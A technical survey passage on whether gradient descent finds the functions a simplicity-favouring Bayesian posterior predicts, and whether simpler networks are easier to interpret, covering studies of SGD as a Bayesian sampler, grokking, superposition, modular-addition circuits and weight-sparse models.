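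Simplicity measured by the share of weight space or by the learning coefficient depends on the architecture, much as the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A single neuron cannot compute "the inputs differ", so that function has a probability of zero, but a network with a hidden layer can compute it. A developer who changes the architecture therefore changes which functions count as simple, even if the penalty and the data stay the same.

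## Whether simplicity predicts what gradient-based training finds

If training ends at functions with very low posterior probability, the choice of prior has little effect on the network a developer gets. This could happen, because training moves downhill from one random set of weights rather than sampling from the posterior.

### The claim, and one neuron that breaks it

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier from many random starting points, stopping each run when every training label is correct. Let $P_{\text{train}}(f \mid D)$ be the share of runs that end at the function $f$. The claim is that

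$$P_{\text{train}}(f \mid D) \approx P_{\text{B}}(f \mid D)$$

where the right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_{\text{B}}(f \mid D) = \frac{P(f)}{P(D)} \quad \text{if } f \text{ fits every label, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

As before, $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute $f$, and the marginal likelihood $P(D)$ is the sum of $P(f)$ over all functions that fit the data $D$. Among those functions, the posterior is proportional to the prior.

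The single neuron from the previous section, which outputs the sign of $c + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is small enough to check by hand. If the data contain only the inputs $(1, 1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1, -1)$ with label $-1$, four functions fit, with a total prior probability of 30.4%. We train the neuron by gradient descent on the squared difference between its sum and the label. Because $x_1 = x_2$ in both examples, every step changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ equally, so $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its starting value, while $c$ goes to 0 and $w_1 + w_2$ goes to 1. The sum is then $w_1 - w_2$ for the inputs $(1, -1)$ and $w_2 - w_1$ for $(-1, 1)$.

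| Function | Posterior | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Copy $x_1$ | 35.5% | 50% |
| Copy $x_2$ | 35.5% | 50% |
| "And" | 14.5% | 0% |
| "Or" | 14.5% | 0% |

Gradient descent favours the two simplest functions here even more than the posterior does. If training stops as soon as both labels are correct, "and" and "or" still appear in some runs, because 30.4% of random starts fit the data before any training. So simplicity isn't mathematically guaranteed to predict what training finds, and only experiments can show how well it does for larger networks.

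### Estimating both sides

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They identified each trained network's function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$ functions, or about $10^{30}$. Depending on the experiment, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks and counted how often each list of labels came up.

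The posterior is harder to estimate, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 labels. Mingard and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, which is what a network with random weights becomes as its layers get infinitely wide. With one hidden layer of $H$ units, the output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\phi(u_j \cdot x)$$

where $\phi$ is the unit's non-linear function and the weights $u_j$ and $v_j$ are random. This is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. If each $v_j$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the outputs for two inputs have the covariance

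$$\mathrm{Cov}\left[f(x), f(x')\right] = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\phi(u \cdot x)\,\phi(u \cdot x')\right]$$

This average is the kernel of the Gaussian process, and deeper networks require repeating the calculation layer by layer. With squared error, the posterior given the training labels has an exact formula. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from this posterior, converted each to 100 labels by taking signs, and counted them in the same way. With cross-entropy, the posterior has no exact formula, so they needed a further approximation, which made the estimates less accurate.

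### The evidence that training follows the posterior

The claim began as an assumption. Valle Pérez and colleagues wanted to bound the test error of trained networks with a theorem similar to the one by Germain and colleagues. For random draws from a posterior that fits all $m$ training labels, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the expected error $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1 - \varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(D)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m - 1}$$

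With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% requires a marginal likelihood of at least $10^{-452}$. A prior that made all labellings equally probable would give only $10^{-3010}$. Applying the theorem to trained networks relied on the informal assumption that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples the weights with zero training error "close to uniformly". The resulting bounds correlated well with the true error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

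Mingard and colleagues' main experiment supports the assumption. The trained networks had an average test error of 1.88%, compared with 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The probabilities of individual functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas an average function that fits the data has a probability of $10^{-30}$. Agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. The researchers found similar, sometimes looser agreement with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, with an LSTM on film reviews, and on 301 radar measurements.

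The agreement on 913 functions is less impressive than the number suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of one probability per image. The agreement may therefore reflect little more than which few images are hard. The test sets also had only 50 to 100 inputs, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks to train. Two networks could give the same 100 labels and still differ on unfamiliar inputs, as the copies of BERT did when subject and object were swapped.

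The agreement also depends on clean labels. When Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels, the functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training runs. Trained networks averaged 13.4% error, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The researchers plausibly suggest that when one function takes up vastly more of weight space than another, a random start is far more likely to lie on a path towards it, and the details of the optimiser hardly matter. On this account, noisy labels narrow these differences in volume, so the details matter more.

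Optimiser settings affected the error even with clean labels. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512, although the prior and the data were the same. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but the larger batch size more than doubled the error, which would still matter to an engineer.

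### Which prior the experiments tested

The prior in these experiments is the distribution of starting weights, not one implied by a penalty. The results therefore don't show that changing a penalty would change the trained network in the way the posterior predicts. In the closest test, Mingard and colleagues changed the architecture by adding max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image. The function with the fewest errors then became more probable under both training and the posterior.

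As with normalisation layers, changing the width of the prior may have no effect. For example, doubling every weight in a ReLU classifier without biases leaves every label the same. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that changing the weight distribution barely changed the probabilities in their small network with seven inputs.

Other networks are more sensitive to the width of the prior. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025), the probability of a function under random weights fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). This preference for simple functions weakened, and generalisation suffered, in a "chaotic" regime, where successive layers magnify small differences between inputs. A wider prior gives larger random weights, which can push some networks into this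 regime.

### Guessing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues trained networks without gradient descent. Their "Guess and Check" method draws random weights until a set fits the training data, which gives an exact draw from the posterior without a Gaussian process. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all weights that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't.

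Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) summarise the evidence on both sides in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* Chiang and colleagues reported that guessing generalised about as well as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein disputed this in 2024, arguing that other features of the experiments had affected the comparison. In their own experiments, guessing generalised worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and extra width improved results for gradient descent but not for guessing.

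These experiments had to be very small because the average number of guesses is $1/P(D)$, where $P(D)$ is the marginal likelihood. The neuron above needs only 3.3 guesses, but 32 examples with two classes would need $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, if all labellings were equally probable. A prior that favours the right labelling reduces the number of guesses, but the number still rises quickly with more data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples.

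### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues looked for a case where they could prove which method generalises. The task is to recover a hidden matrix, known to have low rank, from a few measurements. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of every other. If a rank-one 2×2 matrix has 2 and 4 in the top row and 3 below the 2, the missing entry must be 6. A learner that doesn't favour low rank could put any number there.

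The network is a product of weight matrices, $W = W_d \cdots W_2 W_1$, optionally with non-linear units between them. Its width is the size of the inner matrices and its depth is $d$. The first theorem covers units whose output changes sign when their input does, including linear units. As the width grows, the chance that a guessed network fitting the measurements also predicts the unseen measurements approaches the chance for a network drawn without looking at the data. For a Gaussian prior and width $k$, the difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. This happens because the entries of a very wide random product are nearly independent, so the measured entries carry almost no information about the rest.

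Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product is close to rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, the probability that guessing fails falls to zero at least as fast as $1/d$. This second theorem requires linear units, suitable measurements, and a prior that keeps the size of the product fixed.

Experiments with rank-one 5×5 matrices and 15 measurements were consistent with both theorems. With linear and tanh units, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth tested. However, it started from much smaller weights than those drawn from the prior used for guessing, so the comparison changed both the initial distribution and the search method.

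Different inputs explain most of the apparent conflict between the first theorem and the results on digits, which Mingard and colleagues obtained with wide networks and a Gaussian process of infinite width. Each column of the matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so these inputs are orthogonal. For the units the theorem covers, the kernel between orthogonal inputs is zero. Two images of the same digit, however, overlap a great deal, so their kernel is large and a label for one is informative about the other. The theorem therefore describes a prior with no useful preference for the task, and wide networks don't always have such a prior.

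### A bias that no norm describes

The same setting provides a counterexample to the idea that gradient descent favours small weights. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020), Razin and Cohen considered a 2×2 matrix with one unknown entry, $x$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A penalty on the sum of squares would set the top-left entry $x$ to 0, but gradient descent on a product of matrices can make $x$ grow without limit. If the steps are very small and the starting factors are balanced in size, the determinant of the product never changes sign, and it is positive for half of all random starts. Suppose it is positive, and training has brought the two off-diagonal entries to 1 and the bottom-right entry to a small value $c$. The determinant is then $xc - 1$, so $x$ must be larger in magnitude than $1/c$. At $c = 0.01$, $x$ must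 exceed 100. As training improves the fit, $c$ approaches zero, so the magnitude of $x$ and every norm of the matrix go to infinity.

Meanwhile the matrix gets closer to rank one. It would have exactly rank one if its entries were 100, 1, 1 and 0.01, because each row would then be a multiple of the other. Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes the bias better than any norm does. Low rank is still a form of simplicity, because a large matrix of rank one takes far fewer numbers to describe than an arbitrary one. But a developer who used a Gaussian or Laplace prior on the matrix to predict the result of training would get the value of $x$ badly wrong.

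### Counting the networks that fit hundreds of images

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the disagreement about guessing came from differences in the amount of training data. Yang and colleagues (2026) had used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein, along with methods from molecular simulation, and found that the most common solutions often generalised at least as well as those found by SGD. Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of intermediate size on networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to $+1$ or $-1$.

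Such a network has a finite number of weight settings, so in principle one can count how many have training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Call this number $g(A, Q)$. Random draws would never reach the rare settings that fit every training image. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which comes from physics, reaches them with a guided random walk:

1. Start with the same estimate of $g$ everywhere.
2. Flip a few weights, and accept the change with probability $\min\left(1,\; g(A, Q)/g(A', Q')\right)$, where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the new accuracies.
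3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current accuracies by a factor above 1, which makes the walk less likely to return.
4. When the walk has visited all accuracies about equally often, reset the visit counts, reduce the factor and continue.

The estimates settle at values proportional to the true counts. Among networks that fit all the training images, guessing would almost always give the test accuracy with the highest count. The largest runs took 645 hours. The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for the smallest network with ten classes. "Gradient descent" uses all the training images at every step, and SGD uses small batches.

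| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

On MNIST, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate.

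The trend is less clear than this suggests. Between 300 and 600 images, SGD's advantage shrank in only three of the six combinations of network and data set. A gap in percentage points also tends to narrow when both accuracies rise. The ratio of errors grew on MNIST, where random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, but it fell from 1.7 to 1.4 on Fashion-MNIST. Extrapolating to the 10,000 images of the earlier experiment would be a guess, and Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

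### Measuring the volume around one network

Neither guessing nor counting works for large networks, but researchers can still estimate the volume around a trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's output probabilities differ from the original by a set amount. They call the distance moved the radius $r$ in that direction. In $n$ dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$ over all directions, so they estimate it by repeating the measurement in many random directions.

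The exponent makes the average very hard to estimate. With 1,000 weights, a direction whose radius is 10% longer counts $1.1^{1000} \approx 10^{41}$ times as much, and a random sample of directions nearly always misses the longest ones. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often, using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores, and correct for the uneven sampling. The estimates are still likely to be too low, and nobody knows by how much. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability of randomly drawing an equivalent network to be about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

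Comparisons between networks are more informative. One experiment compared an image network with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, with a "poisoned" version that was also rewarded for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still had a low training loss but generalised worse, and by the end of training it had a smaller estimated volume. The difference in volume also appeared on training images where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. This supports a link between volume and generalisation, but it doesn't show that training selects networks by volume, because the poisoned network was trained on a different objective.

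### Delayed generalisation as a change of region

The free-energy formula makes a more specific prediction, because it compares regions of weight space rather than whole sets of functions. For two regions $A$ and $B$ with average losses $L$ and learning coefficients $\lambda$, the log of the posterior odds is approximately

$$\log\frac{p(A \mid D)}{p(B \mid D)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

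When two regions have equal losses, a difference of 1 in $\lambda$ gives odds of $n$ to 1 in favour of the region with the lower $\lambda$. The formula also predicts abrupt switches between regions, which may correspond to stages of training. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that changes in the estimated $\lambda$ of small language models coincided with new linguistic abilities.

Grokking is a striking example, in which a network fits its training data early, generalises poorly for a long time, and then suddenly improves on new data. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a move from a memorising region with a high $\lambda$ to a generalising region with a lower one. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to add two numbers modulo 53 and averaged the results over 100 random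 seeds. The estimated $\lambda$ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums increased, although the estimate used only training data. Average curvature peaked at about the same time but rose again after the network generalised, while $\lambda$ continued to fall.

The measurements support this interpretation better than the accompanying formulas do. For this network, Cullen and colleagues' formulas give a $\lambda$ of at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for generalising, which ranks them in the wrong order. Only the first formula treats the hidden weights as frozen, so the two numbers aren't really comparable. The second number can also be too high if some hidden units duplicate others.

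The theory can't predict when the change happens. Free energy describes how the region where the posterior concentrates depends on the number of examples, but during grokking that number stays fixed and only the number of training steps grows. Cullen and colleagues use $\lambda$ to identify this region, and treat the timing as a question about the optimiser's dynamics.

### Steering which rule a network learns

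If a lower $\lambda$ makes a solution more likely, a developer could change the training data to raise $\lambda$ for an unwanted solution. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried this on the parentheses task from the first section, where a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit the training strings perfectly.

They ran a Langevin sampler near networks that had learned each rule, and measured the covariance between the loss on each training string and the total loss. This covariance indicates how $\lambda$ would change if the string had more weight in training. Giving more weight to strings such as "(())))", which nest properly except for two extra closing marks at the end, should raise $\lambda$ for the nesting rule. Giving more weight to strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing marks should raise it for the counting rule. Both rules reject all of these strings,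 so their labels don't distinguish between the rules.

Wang and Murfet added extra strings of each type to the data and trained 100 new networks on each version. The last column gives average accuracy on the unfamiliar strings, where the nesting rule is right and the counting rule is wrong.

| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | More counting | 0.004 |
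| Extra "almost equal" strings | More nesting | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as planned. It raised $\lambda$ for the nesting solutions and hardly changed it for the counting ones, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second also moved the results in the intended direction, but it did so by lowering $\lambda$ for both kinds of solution, and more for the nesting ones, when it was meant to raise $\lambda$ for the counting ones. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory may not hold for changes this large, because it assumes tiny changes to the data.

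Part of the first result could have a simpler explanation. Strings that fail only because of a surplus at the end emphasise counting, and a person might have guessed their effect without computing $\lambda$. The experiment didn't compare the method with such guesses.

The results on the original data are also hard for the theory to explain. Most networks trained on these data learned the other rule, but a minority learned to nest. If there were 100,000 training strings, posterior odds of 70 to 30 would require the two values of $\lambda$ to differ by less than 0.1, unless the terms omitted from the formula happened to compensate. More likely, different starting points led networks to different rules, and the networks kept those rules as training continued, whatever the posterior odds.

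Wang and Murfet also tested a language model with 3 million parameters. When they ignored the loss on tokens that continue a repeated phrase, the circuit that copies such phrases almost entirely failed to form, and it formed sooner when they gave those tokens more weight in the loss. These results show that changing the loss can control a circuit's formation, but most theories of learning would predict them.

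### Why gradient descent is not a Bayesian sampler

Watanabe's result concerns the posterior, which depends on volume and fit, and its derivation doesn't involve where training starts or what path it takes. Any procedure that samples from the posterior must therefore follow the free-energy formula once $n$ is large enough. The Langevin method samples from the posterior in principle, but Scherlis and Belrose note that for deep networks it would take unrealistically long to reach its final distribution.

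Ordinary gradient descent doesn't approach the posterior even when the loss is quadratic. Suppose the starting weights have variance 1 in every direction. After training for a time $t$ with very small steps, the variance in a direction with curvature $h$ is $e^{-2ht}$, whereas the posterior variance under a wide prior is proportional to $1/h$. With curvatures of 1 and 10, the posterior variance is 10 times larger in the flat direction than in the steep one. After training for $t = 1$, the variance of the weights is 66 million times larger in the flat direction. Random noise of equal strength in all directions would eventually correct this, but the noise in SGD doesn't because it is stronger in steep directions.

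Scherlis and Belrose consider it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior. They prefer the weaker claim that training chooses between regions in proportion to their volume but doesn't follow the posterior inside a region. Even if they are right, the choice of region may not determine the function. In the one-neuron example, all the weights that fit the two labels form a single connected region containing four different functions.

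Wang and Murfet also call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and regard their results as further evidence for it. The table lists the main tests.

| Claim | Setting | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finds functions in proportion to their posterior probability | Mingard and colleagues, even and odd digits | Close agreement, but poor with 20% random labels | 10,000 training and 100 test images |
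| Guessing weights generalises as well as gradient descent | Chiang and colleagues; Peleg and Hein | Disputed, with worse results from guessing in the later study | At most 32 examples in the later study |
| The same | Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | False for wide networks, true for deep ones | Proofs, and 5×5 matrices |
| The advantage of gradient descent shrinks with more data | Pakman and colleagues, binary weights | Mostly true in percentage points, not always in ratio of errors | 30 to 600 images |
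| Some norm describes the bias of gradient descent | Razin and Cohen, matrix completion | False | Proof for 2×2 matrices |
| Networks that generalise better have more volume around them | Scherlis and Belrose, poisoned and normal networks | True at the end of training | 3.4 million weights |
| Grokking is a move to a region with a lower learning coefficient | Cullen and colleagues, addition modulo 53 | Consistent with the estimates, but timing unexplained | One hidden layer, 100 seeds |
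| Changing learning coefficients changes which rule a network learns | Wang and Murfet, parentheses | True in both directions, once by an unintended route | 100 small transformers per data set |

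## Whether simpler networks are easier to inspect

Even if training always found the simplest network that fits the data, people might be unable to read it. Whether they can depends on the sense in which it is simple. In some small networks, the lowest weight norm coincides with the shortest readable formula, but in others the more economical network is harder to read.

### Networks that spell out formulas

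The best case for the premise comes from Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, who studied networks whose weights translate directly into logic. Their inputs and output are each 0 or 1. A formula in disjunctive normal form describes such a function as a list of clauses joined by "or", where each clause joins inputs or negated inputs by "and". For example, the function "copy $x_3$ if $x_2$ is 1, and otherwise copy $x_1$" has the formula

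$$(x_1 \text{ and not } x_2) \;\text{ or }\; (x_2 \text{ and } x_3)$$

Its length is four, because inputs appear in it four times.

Mingard's networks have one hidden unit per clause. The weight from an input is $+1$ if the clause contains that input, $-1$ if it contains the negated input, and 0 if it contains neither. The unit's bias is 1 minus the number of $+1$ weights. For the example, this gives

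$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 + x_3 - 1)$$

Each unit outputs 1 when its clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if $h_1 + h_2 > 0$. One more sign can negate the whole formula.

The same function also has longer formulas. One lists every input for which the output is 1, which takes four clauses of three inputs each, so its length is 12. Every non-zero weight is $+1$ or $-1$, so the sum of squared first-layer weights equals the number of non-zero weights in that layer, which is the length of the formula. This sum is 4 for the short formula and 12 for the long one. Mingard proves that networks and formulas correspond one to one, apart from the order of the units, so the smallest sum of squared first-layer weights for a function is the length of its shortest formula, $K(f)$.

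Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ then has a simple approximate effect on the posterior:

$$P_\lambda(f \mid D) \propto e^{-\lambda K(f)}\, P_0(f \mid D)$$

where $P_0$ is the posterior without weight decay. Mingard tested this on functions of seven inputs, using a sampler that makes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them according to the fit and the norm. One target function was whether an odd number of the first four inputs are 1, which takes eight clauses of four inputs each. With weight decay, the network learned exactly these eight clauses and made no errors on the test inputs. Without it, the weights became fairly sparse but did not settle on the exact formula.

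The approximation assumes that the smallest network for a function accounts for most of that function's posterior probability. This requires a strong penalty, because large networks far outnumber small ones. In the example with four relevant inputs, a spare hidden unit can be blank or hold any of 216 redundant clauses without changing the function. If the penalty on the squared norm had the reported strength of $\lambda = 0.01$, such a unit would be blank in only about one draw in 200. The effective penalty in the experiment was presumably stronger than the reported value.

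A more serious limitation is that weight decay counts connections only when the weights can't take intermediate values. Suppose an ordinary network has two identical inputs whose weights must add up to 1. The squared penalty is $1^2 = 1$ if the network uses one input and $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ if it uses both equally, so weight decay favours the extra connection. There is some evidence that, for short formulas, ordinary networks use hidden units like $h_2$ above, with positive weights and a negative bias. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained networks on logical formulas and looked for these units. With few clauses, nearly all the units with positive weights also had a negative bias. The pattern weakened at around 15 to 20 clauses, and in the larger networks it did so before accuracy fell.

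Formula length isn't always a good measure of the effort a person needs to understand a function either. It's easy to ask whether an odd number of the seven inputs are 1, but the shortest formula for this function has 64 clauses and a length of 448. A person would describe the function with a running count, which this kind of formula can't express. Mingard's networks never learned the function, and more training data lowered their test accuracy.

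### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. The most readable arrangement would give each feature its own unit, but a network can often lower its loss by storing more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this superposition and studies it in a very small network, whose equations *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets out:

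$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^\top h + b)$$

The input $x$ lists how strongly each feature is present. The network compresses $x$ into a shorter list, $h$, and then computes an estimate of $x$ from $h$.

Five features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 72° apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, the network recovers any single active feature perfectly, because the bias cancels the overlap with neighbouring directions. Problems begin when two features are active at once:

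| Active features | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, both active features disappear and an absent one appears instead. Such errors matter little if features are rare. Among inputs with any active feature, only about 2% have two or more if each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, compared with 84% if each is present in half. Accordingly, the trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* began to represent features in shared dimensions when the features were rare enough.

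When features share units, a network is harder to inspect one unit at a time. In the pentagon, the first unit responds to all five features and the second to four of them. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a language model unit that might respond to city names, date formats and programming keywords, and notes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing units. This is a problem for safety work, where an inspector may be looking for a mechanism that seldom operates.

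Whether superposition is simple depends on the measure of simplicity. The pentagon uses two units instead of five, but it needs nine non-zero weights and five biases. A network with a separate unit for each feature needs five non-zero weights and no biases. A limit on the number of units favours the network with superposition, while a penalty on each connection favours the more readable network if enough units are available.

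More units may not be enough, though. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic units can also arise incidentally, through noise or regularisation that encourages sparsity, even when there are enough dimensions.

Some ordinary networks can be read despite superposition. Researchers often inspect a network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a few active features from a long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the original units give as sparse a description as these learned features, and they trace circuits directly through the units. A short list of relevant units makes inspection easier, but each unit may still have several meanings.

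### Addition on a circle

A network can also be simple and well organised yet hard to read because its algorithm is unfamiliar. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It had to add the two numbers and subtract 113 whenever the total exceeded 112. Like the network that added modulo 53, it grokked, beginning to answer new pairs correctly after about 10,000 passes over the data.

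A person would carry out the sum as stated. The network instead treats the numbers as rotations, like hours on a clock face, at several frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$:

1. It converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, which give positions on a circle.
2. It combines the two rotations into one. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, it uses the identity $\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and the matching identity for the sine.
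3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and adds the results over all the frequencies it uses.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because all five cosines peak together only at the correct answer.

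The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found that the final weights consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, with a remainder below 0.55%. Replacing the network's output scores with the formula's reduced the test loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

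Regularisation helped to make the network readable. Nanda and colleagues found that without it the network did not generalise. With weight decay, the circular algorithm formed gradually alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay then removed those answers, leaving an inspector only one mechanism to understand. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats training on this task as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

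But reading that mechanism took expertise. An inspector who looked at the raw weights and activity would see waves with no obvious connection to addition. Nanda and colleagues found the structure only after applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. The transform showed that only six of a possible 56 frequencies had substantial weight in the input layer.

How readable a network seems can depend heavily on the mathematics used to inspect it. Researchers had concluded that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime used many frequencies at once, and so had a less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this conclusion to the use of a transform suited to addition. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 4 is $3^4$ and 5 is $3^5$. Their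 product is $3^9$, which equals $3^3$ because the powers of 3 repeat every six steps, and $3^3$ is 6. Reordering the numbers by exponent made the same weights look sparse and showed that the network used the clock algorithm.

An explanation of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that different training settings produce different mechanisms for modular addition. Networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (56 here), while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

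### Forcing weights to zero

These examples suggest penalising the tangle itself instead of hoping that a general preference for simplicity will remove it. Gao and colleagues did this by limiting the number of connections in their Python models. The count of non-zero weights is what a spike-and-slab prior would charge for, but they set a fixed budget instead. Each training step works as follows:

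1. AdamW updates all the weights as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, the largest weights in absolute value stay and the rest become zero.
3. The share that stays shrinks over the course of training, from all the weights to the chosen target.

A weight at zero can become non-zero again, because the optimiser keeps computing its gradient. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The models also limit activity, but less strictly, allowing about a quarter of the signals at each point to be non-zero.

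To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node a switch. A node is a single unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's main stream of signals. A node that is switched off outputs its average value. They then trained only the switches, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on circuit size. Because an on-off switch has no useful gradient, they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

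The circuit for closing quotation marks, mentioned in the first section, is simple enough to describe completely. In the first layer, one unit is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

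The main comparison was between a sparse model and a dense model with similar loss on general Python code. Averaged over the 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Matching general loss matters because a less capable model might have small circuits simply by doing less.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but a less capable model, with a higher general loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gave both smaller circuits and a lower loss. Doubling the width makes each matrix four times as large, so stating the position of each non-zero weight takes two more bits. In a code that lists these positions, the wider model therefore has a longer description, even though its smaller circuits make it easier to read.

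Even the small circuits are connected to the rest of the network. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections its main components have. The circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested uses four of the 283 connections its channels have. Gao and colleagues think they could have found the first circuit without a specific task to guide them, but probably not the second. They add that in more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

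The largest obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team explains that zero weights guarantee clean interactions between features, but calls the extra computation a "terrible cost". Gao and colleagues expect better software and optimisation to help, but doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They haven't been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but don't expect to train a readable frontier model this way.

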